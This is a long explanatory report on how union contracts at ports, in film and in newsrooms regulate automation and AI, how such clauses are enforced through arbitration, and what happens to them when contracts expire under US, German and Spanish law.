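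Angell's figures support the argument about density, though less strongly than USMX suggested. The Bayonne terminal's capacity rose from 435,000 to 1.1 million container lifts a year, but its site also grew from 100 acres to 170, so capacity per acre rose by about half. Virginia International Gateway, with 56 RMGs, can handle 2.2 million TEUs (twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container traffic) a year on about 291 acres, or roughly 7,600 per acre. Maher Terminals in New Jersey, which uses individually driven straddle carriers, moves over 3 million a year on 450 acres, or roughly 6,700 per acre. The real gap may be smaller, because the Virginia figure is capacity and the Maher figure is actual traffic.

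Dennis Daggett argued that the cranes did not outperform human-operated equipment, that their real purpose was "job elimination", and that their dependence on communications networks exposed ports to hacking. An unnamed terminal manager in New Jersey partly agreed on productivity, telling Angell that there was very little difference in working hours per lift and that the benefit was better use of land.

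USMX and the union could both be right about jobs, because a terminal that needs fewer operators for each container may still employ more people if it handles many more containers. Some of the extra cargo may come from another ILA port, however. The compromise lets employers have the denser yards but doesn't let them assign several new cranes to one operator at the busiest times. If they mainly wanted density, as they claimed, they gave up fairly little.

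### The right to automate on the West Coast

West Coast port employers have the right to automate terminals fully. The Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargains for them, dates this right to 2008, when the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) agreed to automated terminals in return for substantial benefits. PMA (2019), a letter to Los Angeles harbour officials, quotes a description of the deal as a "quid pro quo" in which the union gained maintenance and repair work at new terminals, including on automated equipment, and agreed to "reinforce" the employers' right to use that equipment. The word "reinforce" suggests that employers believed they already had some such right.

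The current *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document* between the ILWU and PMA runs to July 2028. Section 15 forbids the union to interfere with the employers' right to use "labor-saving devices", as long as the employers observe the contract's safety and welfare protections and avoid speedup, meaning an onerous workload for the individual worker. Section 1.72 acknowledges that robotic terminals necessarily displace traditional longshore work. It treats maintaining and repairing the new machines as the "functional equivalent" of the lost jobs and reserves that work for the ILWU.

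On the West Coast, an employer only has to "make every effort" to discuss a major change with the union in advance. If there is a dispute about Section 15, a joint committee meets within 72 hours, an arbitrator holds a hearing within another 72, and the arbitrator decides within 72 more. The East Coast process can take more than twenty times as long. Work on the West Coast continues while a dispute is pending, so delay hurts the union, but an East Coast operator cannot buy the equipment until the dispute is over.

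The ILWU mainly negotiates how many people an automated terminal must employ. A letter attached to the 2022 contract sets minimum staffing for terminals that introduce automated equipment. For example, it requires one mechanic per ship-to-shore crane, half a mechanic per automated stacking crane and a quarter per automated guided vehicle. A terminal with 10 ship-to-shore cranes, 40 stacking cranes and 60 guided vehicles would need at least 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 mechanics once fully built. That total covers all shifts from Monday to Friday, and the employer may still lay mechanics off if cargo volume falls. The letter doesn't change staffing agreements at the four Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals it lists as exceptions, even if they expand their automation.

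The West Coast contract bars operators from running cargo-handling equipment remotely from outside the terminal. Until the contract ends, they also may not introduce machines that fit or remove the locking cones between containers if this would displace the longshoremen who do it by hand. The pay guarantee plan, which provides a weekly income to eligible registered workers who can't get full-time work, also covers people who lose work to technology.

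### What this means for AI software

Article XI of the East Coast contract, which doesn't mention AI, regulates a technology according to whether it changes staffing, job functions or human control. Calling a system AI or ordinary software therefore doesn't change the procedure a port operator must follow. A system that uses AI to steady a crane's load would count as help for the crane operator, which the parties have promised to pursue. Software that predicts which cranes need repair might qualify as minor technology, unless it cut mechanics' hours. Software that let one person run four new cranes during a busy shift would break the staffing minimum, however it worked.

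This approach has an advantage over a legal definition of AI, which can become outdated or exclude a simpler program that eliminates just as many jobs. However, it misses AI that changes the work without changing the number of workers. For example, a system that monitored crane operators and ranked them by speed might leave staffing, hours and control unchanged. The union could argue that the system altered their job functions, but it might not succeed.

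The rules for clerks, who record, check and track cargo, are different because they mention AI. Under Article VIII, employers "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions, such as planning where containers go on a ship and recording their location in the yard. The procedure in Article XI does not seem to let employers avoid this ban, so the ban is stricter than the rules for crane operators.

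The next sentence of Article VIII makes the ban harder to interpret. It requires employers to bring any technology that affects clerks' traditional work to the New Technology Committee, and its examples include optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads container numbers from camera images. Modern OCR often relies on machine learning. If reading a container number is a clerical function, the first sentence could ban the same software that the second requires employers to bring to the committee. The most likely way to reconcile them is that employers may use such software if a clerk still does the job with its help. The contract takes this approach to deliveries and pickups at the gate, where a clerk must visually confirm every movement in real time, not from a recording.

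Software can also change after an operator buys it, as when a supplier uses a routine update to add an AI planning feature to the terminal operating system, the program that tracks containers and directs work. The purchase rule might not apply, since the operator would have bought nothing new, but Article VIII requires any change to the system that alters job functions to go to the committee. It also gives designated clerks the right to review major updates with management before the updates take effect. The clerks don't get to see cybersecurity updates or changes that leave the system's functions alone, so the employer will often be the first to decide whether the clerks should see an update.

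## How are AI clauses enforced while the contract runs?

Because of the no-strike promise, a union that thinks an employer has broken an AI clause usually has to take the dispute to grievance arbitration. The clause is therefore about as effective as the arbitration that enforces it, and arbitration helps only if the union finds out about the breach.

### Why judges leave these disputes to arbitrators

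Section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 lets employers and unions sue in federal court over a broken collective agreement. In *Lincoln Mills* (1957), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could order an employer to arbitrate under this section. It treated the employer's promise to arbitrate as given in exchange for the union's promise not to strike.

In 1960 the United Steelworkers won three Supreme Court cases that left judges very little to decide when a union seeks arbitration. In *American Manufacturing*, the Court held that a judge must send a grievance to arbitration even if it looks hopeless, because the parties agreed to accept an arbitrator's judgment rather than a court's. In *Warrior & Gulf*, a company had contracted out maintenance work while shrinking its own maintenance staff. Its union contract excluded anything "strictly a function of management" from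 arbitration, but the Court ordered arbitration because judges must resolve doubts about coverage in favour of it. A publisher that calls its choice of software a management decision would face the same presumption.

Under *Enterprise Wheel*, a judge must enforce an arbitrator's award that "draws its essence" from the agreement, even if the judge would have read the agreement differently. For example, the actors' contract tests whether an AI-generated performer brings "significant additional value." If an arbitrator ruled that an AI-generated hotel clerk in a thriller met that test, the award would stand even if a judge disagreed. Arbitrators can't ignore plain words, so they have little room to interpret the ban on remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. But where the negotiators chose vague words, the arbitrator in effect decides what the rule means.

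In exchange, the union gives up much of its freedom to strike. Since *Boys Markets* (1970), federal courts have been able to order strikers back to work if their contract sends the dispute to arbitration. The employer can usually also sue the union for damages and dismiss the strikers.

### What a breach costs on the docks

The dock contract has the most detailed penalties. Once a new technology has been through the approval procedure, the ILA can demand an audit of whether it performs as the employer promised. The union and USMX jointly choose an outside auditor, who must start within 60 days and report within 30 days of finishing. If the audit shows that a terminal operator broke the technology article, the operator pays $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund, which supplements dockworkers' wages.

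A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year. The top basic wage on the docks has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so the daily fine equals the basic pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts. An operator that broke the rules to save one or two jobs would lose money.

A large terminal could save more in wages than it pays in fines. Twenty new yard cranes need twenty operators while the terminal is serving ships and trucks together. If the terminal let each person run four cranes, it would need only five operators, saving 15 shifts' pay. Over two shifts, it would save 30 shifts × 8 hours × $54 an hour = $12,960 a day, before overtime and benefits. The fine does not rise with the number of machines. It is even smaller relative to the cost of full automation. The Port of Long Beach put the cost of Middle Harbor, its automated terminal, at about $1.5 billion, and a year of fines would add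 about a quarter of one per cent to that.

The stronger deterrent is the ILA's right to stop work. The contract's no-strike clause has five exceptions, one of which lets the union withhold labour from an operator that has broken the technology article and "refuses to acknowledge the violation". A terminal can't unload ships without longshoremen, so a stoppage would soon cost far more than $10,000 a day. But an operator that admitted the violation, paid the fine and kept the machines running could arguably avoid a stoppage, because it would not have refused to acknowledge the violation.

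The union could then use another exception to refuse service to any employer that defies a final decision of the local or national grievance committee, until the employer fully complies. This exception mentions the committees' decisions but not arbitrators' awards. If the committees deadlocked and an arbitrator ruled for the union, the ILA might have to ask a federal court to enforce the award before it could refuse service.

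### What a breach costs in film

The actors' 2026 deal sets no fixed penalty for producers who break its rules on synthetics, but the union may seek damages that "will not necessarily be limited to" what a human performer would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The day's work that the hotel clerk replaced would cost about $1,017 on a low-budget film. If that were the most a producer could owe, breaking the rules would cost no more than hiring an actor, and the producer would avoid a month of bargaining.

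The new wording removes that ceiling but doesn't replace it with a formula. Labour arbitrators usually compensate for a loss and are reluctant to punish, so the union would have to show that it lost more than one day's pay. It could cite residuals or what it might have won in the bargaining that never happened. It might also borrow the figure of 1.5 session fees from its commercials contract. A producer can't know in advance which of these an arbitrator would accept, and that uncertainty may deter a cautious studio. But the union can't count on a large award.

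An arbitrator's most obvious remedy for writers is to order what the contract promised. If a studio passed off a chatbot's script as an executive's draft and paid a writer only to revise it, the arbitrator could order first-draft pay and restore the writer's credit and separated rights. In *Enterprise Wheel*, the Supreme Court stressed that arbitrators need flexibility in choosing remedies.

Remedies are much weaker if a studio licenses scripts for AI training without notifying the guild. The guild has clearly lost only a chance to ask for a meeting. An arbitrator could order the studio to send the notice and hold the meeting, but would struggle to calculate damages for the delay. The company that bought the licence isn't bound by the writers' contract and could presumably go on training.

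The writers' 2026 deal changed who hears these cases. According to WGA, the parties removed four arbitrators from the Los Angeles panel, added five, and agreed on five for New York. Since courts rarely overturn arbitrators' awards, the choice of arbitrators may matter as much as some of the contract's wording. The deal also pays for audits that the three Hollywood guilds will run together, but these will check for missing residual payments, not undisclosed use of AI.

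### The Politico arbitration

The best-known ruling on an AI clause concerns the PEN Guild's first contract, ratified in 2024. The guild represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

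Politico then launched two AI products without notifying the guild. Live Summaries posted running accounts of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. The Capitol AI Report-Builder let subscribers to Politico's professional service generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' bylined work. The guild filed its first grievances in August, before Politico used Live Summaries for the debate.

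The arbitrator ruled for the guild on both products. He found that Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing and had left factual errors uncorrected. No editor reviewed the reports either, and they contained "glaring errors". Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* cites reports that mixed up politicians. The arbitrator also found that Politico was required to notify the guild and bargain with it in both cases. He wrote that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" if accuracy and accountability are the baseline.

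That remark is about the tools of 2024 and will date quickly, but the reasoning about the contract should last longer. Because the clause tied AI to standards that Politico had already written for its journalists, the arbitrator could compare the AI's output with the company's stylebook without needing a theory of good AI. The arbitrator also treated summarising a televised debate as newsgathering, which was less obvious. Management could have argued that the word covers interviews and research but not a product built from existing coverage. That narrower reading would have removed the human oversight rule from the case and left only the duty to notify and bargain.

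Politico's leaders said they respected the ruling and would follow through on it, and added that "we must adapt quickly" as the media changed. Ponsford (2025) printed their full statement in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*.

After the ruling, the parties still had to negotiate a remedy. Following months of talks, Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The union's account mentions no payment to the journalists. An award binds only the parties to the contract, so other arbitrators don't have to follow the ruling, but unions with similar clauses can cite it.

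The process was slow. The hearing took place on 11 July 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*), nearly a year after the first grievances. The award came on 26 November, 15 months after the convention, and the Report-Builder stayed in service until the settlement the next year. The guild won everything it asked for on the future of the two products, but Politico had already used Live Summaries for the events the tool was built to cover.

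### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA tried a different route in May 2025, when the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players. The AI voice imitated James Earl Jones, who had agreed before his death in 2024 to let an AI company use his recordings. His family supported the project, and the union did not object to the replica itself. It argued that Llama Productions, a subsidiary of *Fortnite*'s developer Epic Games, had replaced, without notice or bargaining, the work of actors whom game companies had previously hired to imitate Vader's voice.

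The union could not take this to arbitration under an AI clause because performers had not yet ratified the new video-game contract. Instead, it filed an unfair labour practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain. According to Newsday, the charge alleged that Llama "failed and refused to bargain in good faith". A charge is an accusation, which an NLRB regional office must investigate before the agency can issue a formal complaint and begin a case.

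The case seems never to have got that far. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relayed posts from 31 July, some by a *Fortnite* leaker, saying that the union had withdrawn the charge. The source is weak, and neither side had confirmed it at the time. But the timing makes sense, since members had approved the new game contract three weeks earlier with 95% in favour, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Once the union had agreed terms for AI voices, it had less reason to pursue a complaint about the lack of such terms.

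If the union did withdraw the charge, nobody ruled on whether an employer must bargain before it replaces voice-matching actors with a licensed replica of the original star. Epic carried on with the technology. In April 2026 it released a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters (Carcasole, update to *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over AI Darth Vader in Fortnite*).

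### Finding out about a breach

Both disputes concerned AI that anyone could see. Politico put its summaries at the top of its homepage, and any *Fortnite* player could talk to Vader. But much of the AI use that contracts restrict happens where outsiders cannot see it.

A chatbot's outline looks like any other outline once an executive has pasted it into a memo, and software that claims to detect AI writing makes too many mistakes for an arbitrator to rely on it alone. A writer who receives the memo might suspect something, but if the studio doesn't hire a writer, no guild member sees the pages. Undisclosed training licences are even harder to discover because the evidence is in a private contract between two companies. On the docks, union members work beside the cranes and would notice a missing operator, but they would be less likely to notice that an update had changed how the terminal's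 software assigns work.

No arbitration award on the AI articles of the Hollywood contracts or the technology article of the dock contract appears to have become public by early December 2026. That doesn't show that employers are complying, since arbitration is private, most grievances settle, and a union can't file a grievance about a breach it hasn't discovered. The same doubt applies to the NewsGuild, which has many contracts with AI clauses but only one widely reported award, at Politico. Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Union Bargaining Tables Are Writing America's Workplace AI Rules* that these clauses are valuable because they force managers to answer concrete questions before they deploy a system. If so, a clause could work well without ever reaching an arbitrator, but the shortage of cases is equally consistent with clauses that are failing.

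Even if a contract doesn't mention AI, an employer's duty to bargain requires it to supply information that the union needs to enforce the contract. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), a union noticed machinery leaving a plant and asked where it was going, because its contract restricted the transfer of work. The company refused to answer. The Supreme Court upheld an order to hand over the information because the union needed it to judge whether its grievances were worth pursuing. A guild that suspects a studio of using AI drafts could ask on the same basis which tools the studio used on a script and who saw the output.

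A union's right to information has limits. In *Detroit Edison* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company withhold its aptitude test questions from a union because disclosure could ruin the tests. A studio could make a similar argument about its prompts or a vendor's trade secrets, though it would probably still have to offer a compromise, such as showing the material to a lawyer under a confidentiality agreement. An employer can also cause delay by refusing, because the union's remedy is another NLRB charge. The Politico guild's parent local filed a charge for refusal to furnish information in August 2025, a few weeks after the arbitration hearing, and the agency approved its withdrawal the next day. The docket (NLRB, 2025) does not list the subject, so the charge may have had nothing to do with AI.

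The larger problem is that the union has to suspect something before it knows what to ask. An audit handles this better because it doesn't depend on a tip. But even the dock contract's audit right is limited, since it applies to technology that "has completed the implementation procedure". An operator that skipped the procedure could argue that there is nothing to audit. The union could still file an ordinary grievance, but it would need its own evidence. The parties also reaffirmed a commitment to develop a verifiable system for auditing the jobs that technology creates, which suggests that they don't have one yet.

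### Decisions that come too late

Fast arbitration matters more in film and news than on the docks, where delay mostly hurts the operator. A studio that uses a synthetic performer without bargaining with the union can release the film long before a hearing. By then the union can realistically hope only for compensation.

Arbitration can be much faster under the dock contract. After the two co-chairs have considered a dispute, the ILA's president or the head of USMX can skip the remaining steps and demand expedited arbitration. An arbitrator must convene a hearing within 24 hours, at the terminal if necessary, and normally rules when it ends. This procedure would suit a dispute over a remotely operated ship-to-shore crane, since the arbitrator could inspect the crane. It would be harder to determine so quickly whether software has reduced clerks' hours.

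A union without such a clause can ask a federal court to block the employer's action until the arbitrator rules. Courts grant these orders sparingly, generally when the action would make a later award meaningless. A court might block the imminent release of a film if the employer hadn't bargained over the synthetic performer in the lead. It almost certainly wouldn't do so over a synthetic clerk in a single scene, because money could compensate for the loss.

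Some newsroom contracts let reporters withhold their bylines without waiting for a hearing. In early 2026 the newspaper company McClatchy was using a tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), unions at the *Miami Herald*, *Kansas City Star*, *Idaho Statesman* and *Sacramento Bee*, and a union covering several newsrooms in Washington State, filed grievances alleging that McClatchy had not given the notice their contracts require for major technological changes. Reporters at the *Bee*, which had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February, also withheld their bylines from the AI versions. McClatchy could still publish those versions, but it couldn't put the reporters' names on them while the grievance was pending.

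### Notice without agreement

The McClatchy grievances also show the limits of a notice clause. If the unions win, an arbitrator can order the company to give notice and discuss the tool, and perhaps to stop using it in the meantime. Unless another clause restricts the tool itself, the company can then give notice, listen to the objections and go on using it.

The writers' guild has a right to meet studios about AI, but an arbitrator can do little if a studio attends every meeting and changes nothing. A duty to bargain is somewhat stronger, but bargaining can also end without agreement.

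Politico might well have launched both products lawfully if it had given 60 days' notice, bargained genuinely, and assigned editors to check them. Following the notice rule would have delayed the launch, and following the oversight rule would have changed what readers saw. Editing every summary during a live debate would also have removed much of the speed that made the product attractive, so Politico might have decided not to launch it.

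## What happens to the AI rules when the contract expires?

When the contract expires, its AI rules mostly stay in force at first. The contract itself is no longer binding, but the status quo rule preserves most of its terms during negotiations. The no-strike promise and most of the right to arbitration end with the contract. Whether a particular AI rule is preserved depends on its subject and wording, and courts disagree about the effect of the wording.

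### The status quo rule

The rule comes from *NLRB v. Katz* (1962). While bargaining with a union of its technical staff, a steel-products company changed its sick leave policy and gave raises without consulting the union. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to refusing to bargain, even though some workers gained from it. If an employer can change a condition whenever it likes, the union cannot meaningfully negotiate over it.

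No contract had expired in *Katz*, but the NLRB later applied its reasoning to the period after expiry, and the courts agreed. In *Litton* (1991), the Supreme Court said that the surviving terms are "no longer agreed-upon terms" but "terms imposed by law".

Since the duty comes from a statute, the union enforces it by filing a charge with the NLRB, not by suing for breach of contract. The duty covers only mandatory subjects, so it might not apply to a choice of machines if the NLRB or a court treated that as a pure business decision. The protection ends if the union gives it up or if bargaining reaches an impasse.

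### What ends on the last day

Besides freeing the union to strike and the employer to lock workers out, expiry ends the employer's duty to arbitrate most new disputes.

*Litton* concerned a change of technology. Nearly a year after its union contract expired, a cheque-printing plant in California shut down one of its two printing processes and laid off ten workers. The union claimed that the layoffs broke the contract's seniority rule and demanded arbitration, but the Court held that the company did not have to arbitrate. A dispute that arises after expiry can still go to an arbitrator if it concerns events before expiry, a right that workers had already earned, or a promise that the parties meant to outlast the contract.

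Suppose a studio gives a writer a chatbot's draft on 20 April 2030 without disclosing where it came from. The writers' contract ends on 1 May, but the guild can still take this breach to arbitration in the summer. If the studio does the same thing on 20 May, the guild will probably have to go to the NLRB.

Losing the arbitrator matters most for vague rules, such as the "significant additional value" test for synthetics in the actors' contract. After expiry, the NLRB would have to decide whether a studio had departed from that test, and federal courts do not have to defer to the NLRB's reading of a contract.

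Some courts have also rejected a way around *Litton*. Labor Relations Update's *Third Circuit Takes Supreme Court Cue and Rejects Implied Union Contracts* (2022) describes how the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware held that an arbitration clause with no time limit of its own expires with the contract. The court overruled an older decision that had let such a clause survive by implication when the parties carried on as before.

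### What an employer may impose at impasse

To decide whether bargaining has reached impasse, the NLRB considers how long the parties have talked, whether they did so in good faith, how important the disputed issue is and whether both sides thought they were deadlocked. The deadlock normally has to cover the whole contract. Port employers could not declare impasse over cranes while wages were still open, unless the dispute over cranes had stalled the whole negotiation, which is quite possible on the docks.

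At impasse the employer may impose only what it had already proposed. It can't impose a new no-strike clause, since only the union can give up the right to strike. If one side later makes a real concession, the impasse ends and both sides must bargain again.

A dispute over the wording of an AI rule therefore matters mainly between expiry and impasse. After impasse, an employer whose final offer dropped the rule can stop observing it, unless the old contract expressly promised that the rule would continue. The parties may take a long time to reach impasse. In one leading case, a Pennsylvania hospital and its nurses bargained for about 17 months without reaching it.

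### Rules with and without their own time limit

In the dock contract, USMX and the union attached an end date to some rules but not to others.

| Rule in the dock contract | Wording on time | Position after 30 September 2030 without a new contract |
|---|---|---|
| No fully automated terminals or container-handling equipment | "during the term of this Master Contract" | Disputed |
| No remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | "during the term of this Master Contract" | Disputed |
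| No new technology before agreement on staffing or completion of the procedure | None | Probably continues, though perhaps without the final arbitration |
| At least one operator per new yard crane during simultaneous gate and vessel work | None | Probably continues |
| No automation or AI for clerical functions | None | Probably continues |
| Formula by which new workers climb to full pay | Continues in extensions and "subsequent Master Contracts" | Continues |
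| No strikes or lockouts | "During the life of this Master Contract" | Ends |

The general clause that ends the contract on 30 September 2030 also applies to all of these rules. If that clause were enough to end the statutory duty, no rule would ever survive expiry, so to end the duty for a particular rule, an employer has to rely on wording attached to it. The two outright bans in the technology article are therefore less secure after expiry than the procedure and the staffing rules.

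Employers could argue that the negotiators chose these time limits deliberately. If a shipping line sells its container chassis, the buyer must promise to keep using ILA mechanics "until September 30, 2030", but the parallel clause on generators for refrigerated containers has no date.

### The cases on "during the term"

The first of three important appeals court rulings came from a dispute in Iowa. Finley Hospital's one-year contract promised that "for the duration of this Agreement" each nurse would get a 3% raise on the anniversary of their hiring. The contract expired in June 2006, and the hospital stopped the raises. In 2015 the NLRB ruled that the hospital should have continued them until the parties reached a new contract or an impasse.

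Beam (2016), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *The Finley Hospital v. National Labor Relations Board*, reversed that ruling. He reasoned that the contract promised a single raise and that the time limit was inseparable from that promise, so the status quo was the salary each nurse had reached. In dissent, Judge Diana Murphy argued that such a phrase marks only when the contractual right ends. The statutory duty applies only after the contract has ended, so in her view a union gives up that protection only if the contract expressly provides that the benefit will end at expiry.

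The D.C. Circuit took a position close to Murphy's the next year in *Wilkes-Barre Hospital Company, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (Sentelle, 2017), which concerned the roughly 450 Pennsylvania nurses mentioned above. Their contract had two kinds of raise. One went to every nurse on fixed dates, and everyone agreed that it stopped at expiry. The other rewarded length of service, and the hospital stopped paying it too because the wage table applied "[d]uring the term of th[e] Agreement". The court ruled for the nurses because that phrase limited their contractual rights but did not mention their statutory ones.

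The third case is the closest to automation. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* had guaranteed some employees five shifts a week under a contract that ended in March 2017. After expiry, while the parties were still bargaining, the newspaper decided to go all-digital and lay off workers. The NLRB found the layoffs unlawful, reasoning that the guarantee was still part of the status quo. But in 2023 the Third Circuit applied ordinary contract principles and held that the guarantee had lapsed, so the newspaper had to bargain only about the effects of its decision. Even the NLRB's majority had accepted that going all-digital was a "core entrepreneurial decision".

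OnLabor's *The Third Circuit Reminds Us Why Courts Should Defer to Agencies* criticised the ruling. It pointed out that the NLRB had given negotiators a clear way to end an obligation, which was to write that it would "terminate" with the contract. The argument for deference has become harder to make since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

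*Finley* may help port employers less than it seems to, because the hospital kept pay where it was while the union wanted it to keep rising. A terminal operator that installed fully automated cranes would be changing conditions, since the contract had kept such cranes out. *Post-Gazette* is better for employers because the newspaper made a real change, based on a new way of producing its product, and won. But a terminal with automated cranes still moves the same containers for the same shipping lines, so the union could argue that the operator is replacing workers within the same business rather than changing the business itself.

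### The NLRB's position in late 2026

The NLRB's own rulings have shifted with its majority. In a 2019 memo, the agency's lawyers concluded that an employer had to continue annual October raises after the contract expired, because the practice was older than the contract and the contract didn't limit it to the term (NLRB, 2019). They also urged the agency's members to overrule their own *Finley* decision. In a separate dispute at the *Post-Gazette* that year, the NLRB narrowed *Finley* so far that the law firm Ogletree Deakins described the result as "effectively reversing" it. A later majority took the union's side on the five-shift guarantee.

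A related dispute is over how easily a contract can authorise changes without bargaining. Under the "contract coverage" test, adopted in *MV Transportation* (2019), a change is lawful if it falls within the ordinary meaning of a power the contract gives the employer. Under the stricter "clear and unmistakable" waiver test, the employer must show that the union knowingly gave up its right to bargain over that change. A clause letting a publisher choose its "methods of production" might cover a chatbot under the first test but probably not under the second. The NLRB returned to the stricter test in its December 2024 *Endurance* decision (NLRB, *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*).

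*Endurance* still appeared to be the law in early December 2026, but it may not last. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) listed it among the precedents that the NLRB's general counsel wants overturned, but told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. Republicans now have a 3–1 majority on the Board, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. That majority reversed its first precedent in September, on workers' outbursts (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). The law firm Taft expects the Board to return to contract coverage, but not quickly, because the agency has a backlog and needs a suitable case (*A New NLRB Majority*).

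The change would matter most while contracts are running. In *Nexstar Broadcasting* (2020), even the majority that favoured contract coverage held that an expired contract authorises later changes only if it expressly provides for them. The nurses won their case even though Sentelle also applied contract coverage.

Carey's objection to two other decisions, *Wendt* and *Tecnocap* (both 2023), could matter more after expiry. These decisions limit an employer's ability to defend a change as a continuation of its past practice. Without them, a publisher that had freely adopted new software under its old contract could argue that adding an AI tool continued that practice. The memo does not cover "during the term" wording, and the United States will elect another president before the dock contract expires, so the NLRB's view in 2030 is hard to predict.

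### 1 October 2030 on the docks

Suppose the dock contract expired at midnight with no successor or extension. Talks are continuing and nobody claims an impasse. A terminal operator in New Jersey announces that it will buy twenty fully automated yard cranes.

The ILA can strike as soon as the contract expires, which is by far its strongest response. The president could ask a federal court to suspend a strike for up to 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act's national emergency procedure, as George W. Bush did in 2002 to end a lockout at West Coast ports. During that time, the dispute would return to the negotiators and the NLRB.

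The union probably can't take the announcement to arbitration, and the $10,000 daily fine for breaking the technology article would be hard to collect without an arbitrator. But if the operator had ordered the cranes in August 2030, while the contract was in force, it would have broken the rule against buying before completing the procedure, and the union could still take that breach to arbitration.

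The union would therefore file a charge with the NLRB within six months, alleging an unlawful unilateral change. The union and the employer would interpret the expired contract very differently.

The union would argue that the words "during the term" limit only the contractual ban, and that statute requires the operator to follow the same rule until there is a new agreement or an impasse. It would cite the nurses' case in the D.C. Circuit and the dissent in *Finley*. It would also argue that the rule against new technology without prior agreement has no time limit of its own, so the operator would have to follow that rule even if the ban had lapsed.

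The operator would read the ban as a six-year promise that it has kept in full. It would argue that the words "during the term" must have some effect, because the negotiators put them in the ban but left them out of the staffing rules. It would also cite the *Post-Gazette* ruling to argue that choosing equipment is an entrepreneurial decision, so it has a duty to bargain only over layoffs and retraining.

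The union has the better argument on the prior-agreement rule, and either side could win on the ban itself. The outcome may depend on which court hears the appeal. An employer that loses before the NLRB can appeal to the D.C. Circuit or to any circuit where it does business. The operator would choose the Third Circuit because it covers New Jersey and decided the *Post-Gazette* case.

A final ruling could take years. The Pennsylvania hospital withheld its raises in January 2014 and lost in the appeals court in May 2017. The Iowa dispute lasted from 2006 to 2016, longer than any dock contract. The NLRB could eventually order the operator to restore the old arrangements and compensate displaced workers. It can ask a court for an injunction in the meantime, but the Supreme Court made such orders harder to get in 2024.

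Cranes take a long time to arrive, so a successor agreement might ban their use before the terminal had them. Software could change work much sooner. Within days of expiry, a terminal operator with modern yard cranes might try to have one person supervise four of them at the busiest times. The union would have a stronger case here, because the minimum of one operator per machine is an ordinary staffing rule with no time limit of its own.

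If the talks reached a genuine impasse in February 2031 and USMX's final offer dropped the automation ban, the operator could install the cranes whichever reading was right, and the union's only remaining option would be to strike. If the final offer kept the ban, the operator couldn't impose a change that its own side had never proposed. It also couldn't leave USMX and negotiate alone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bonanno Linen* (1982) that impasse does not entitle an employer to withdraw from group bargaining.

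### Extending the old contract

If both sides agree to extend the old contract, they can avoid nearly all of this. An extension keeps the term running, so a ban "during the term" stays in force, along with arbitration and the no-strike promise.

The previous dock contract ended on 30 September 2024, and the ILA went on strike the next day. According to the filings listed in the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*, an agreement dated 3 October extended the old contract from 1 October 2024 to 15 January 2025. A second extension, to 31 March 2025, gave both sides time to ratify the tentative deal. They signed the final settlement on 11 March and backdated its six-year term to 1 October 2024.

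Formally, therefore, the docks were never without a contract, although the strike had lasted three days. The old contract's ban on full automation and the right to arbitrate stayed in force for the whole period. In 2012, the two sides had similarly extended the expiring contract to 29 December without changes. The filings show no new long-term agreement until September 2013.

Some US contracts continue from year to year unless one side gives notice, but neither the dock contract nor the writers' contract renews itself. Under the WGA's 2026 memorandum, a studio or the guild may request a new agreement by giving notice 60 to 90 days before expiry, between 31 January and 2 March 2030. The notice must contain detailed proposals, and negotiations must start within 30 days. That leaves at least a month to settle the AI rules and the other terms before the guild is free to strike.

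### Germany and Spain

Statutes in some countries keep an expired agreement in force for longer. Under section 4(5) of Germany's Collective Agreements Act, the legal norms of an agreement continue to apply after it ends until another arrangement replaces them. This after-effect (*Nachwirkung*) has no deadline, and the employer can't end it by reaching a deadlock with the union. The union's duty not to strike over matters in the agreement ends at expiry, much as in the United States.

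The German after-effect is weaker than the US rule in one respect. The "other arrangement" can be an individual contract, so an employer may persuade workers one by one to accept new terms, which a US employer with a union cannot do. German courts have held that the after-effect does not extend to workers hired after the agreement expired, so its coverage shrinks as staff leave. It applies only to norms that govern employment or the workplace, which would include a staffing rule for cranes. A promise made only to the union, for example to consult it before investing, might not qualify. The parties may exclude the after-effect, so German negotiators who want an AI rule to end on a set date have to say so.

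Spain's rule, called *ultraactividad*, is in Article 86 of the Workers' Statute. Once a party has given formal notice to end an agreement and its agreed duration is over, the agreement's own terms determine what happens next. If it has no such terms, it remains in force during the negotiations, except that any promise not to strike lapses when notice is given. After a year without a new agreement, the parties must go to mediation, and to arbitration if they have agreed to it. If those fail, the old agreement remains in force.

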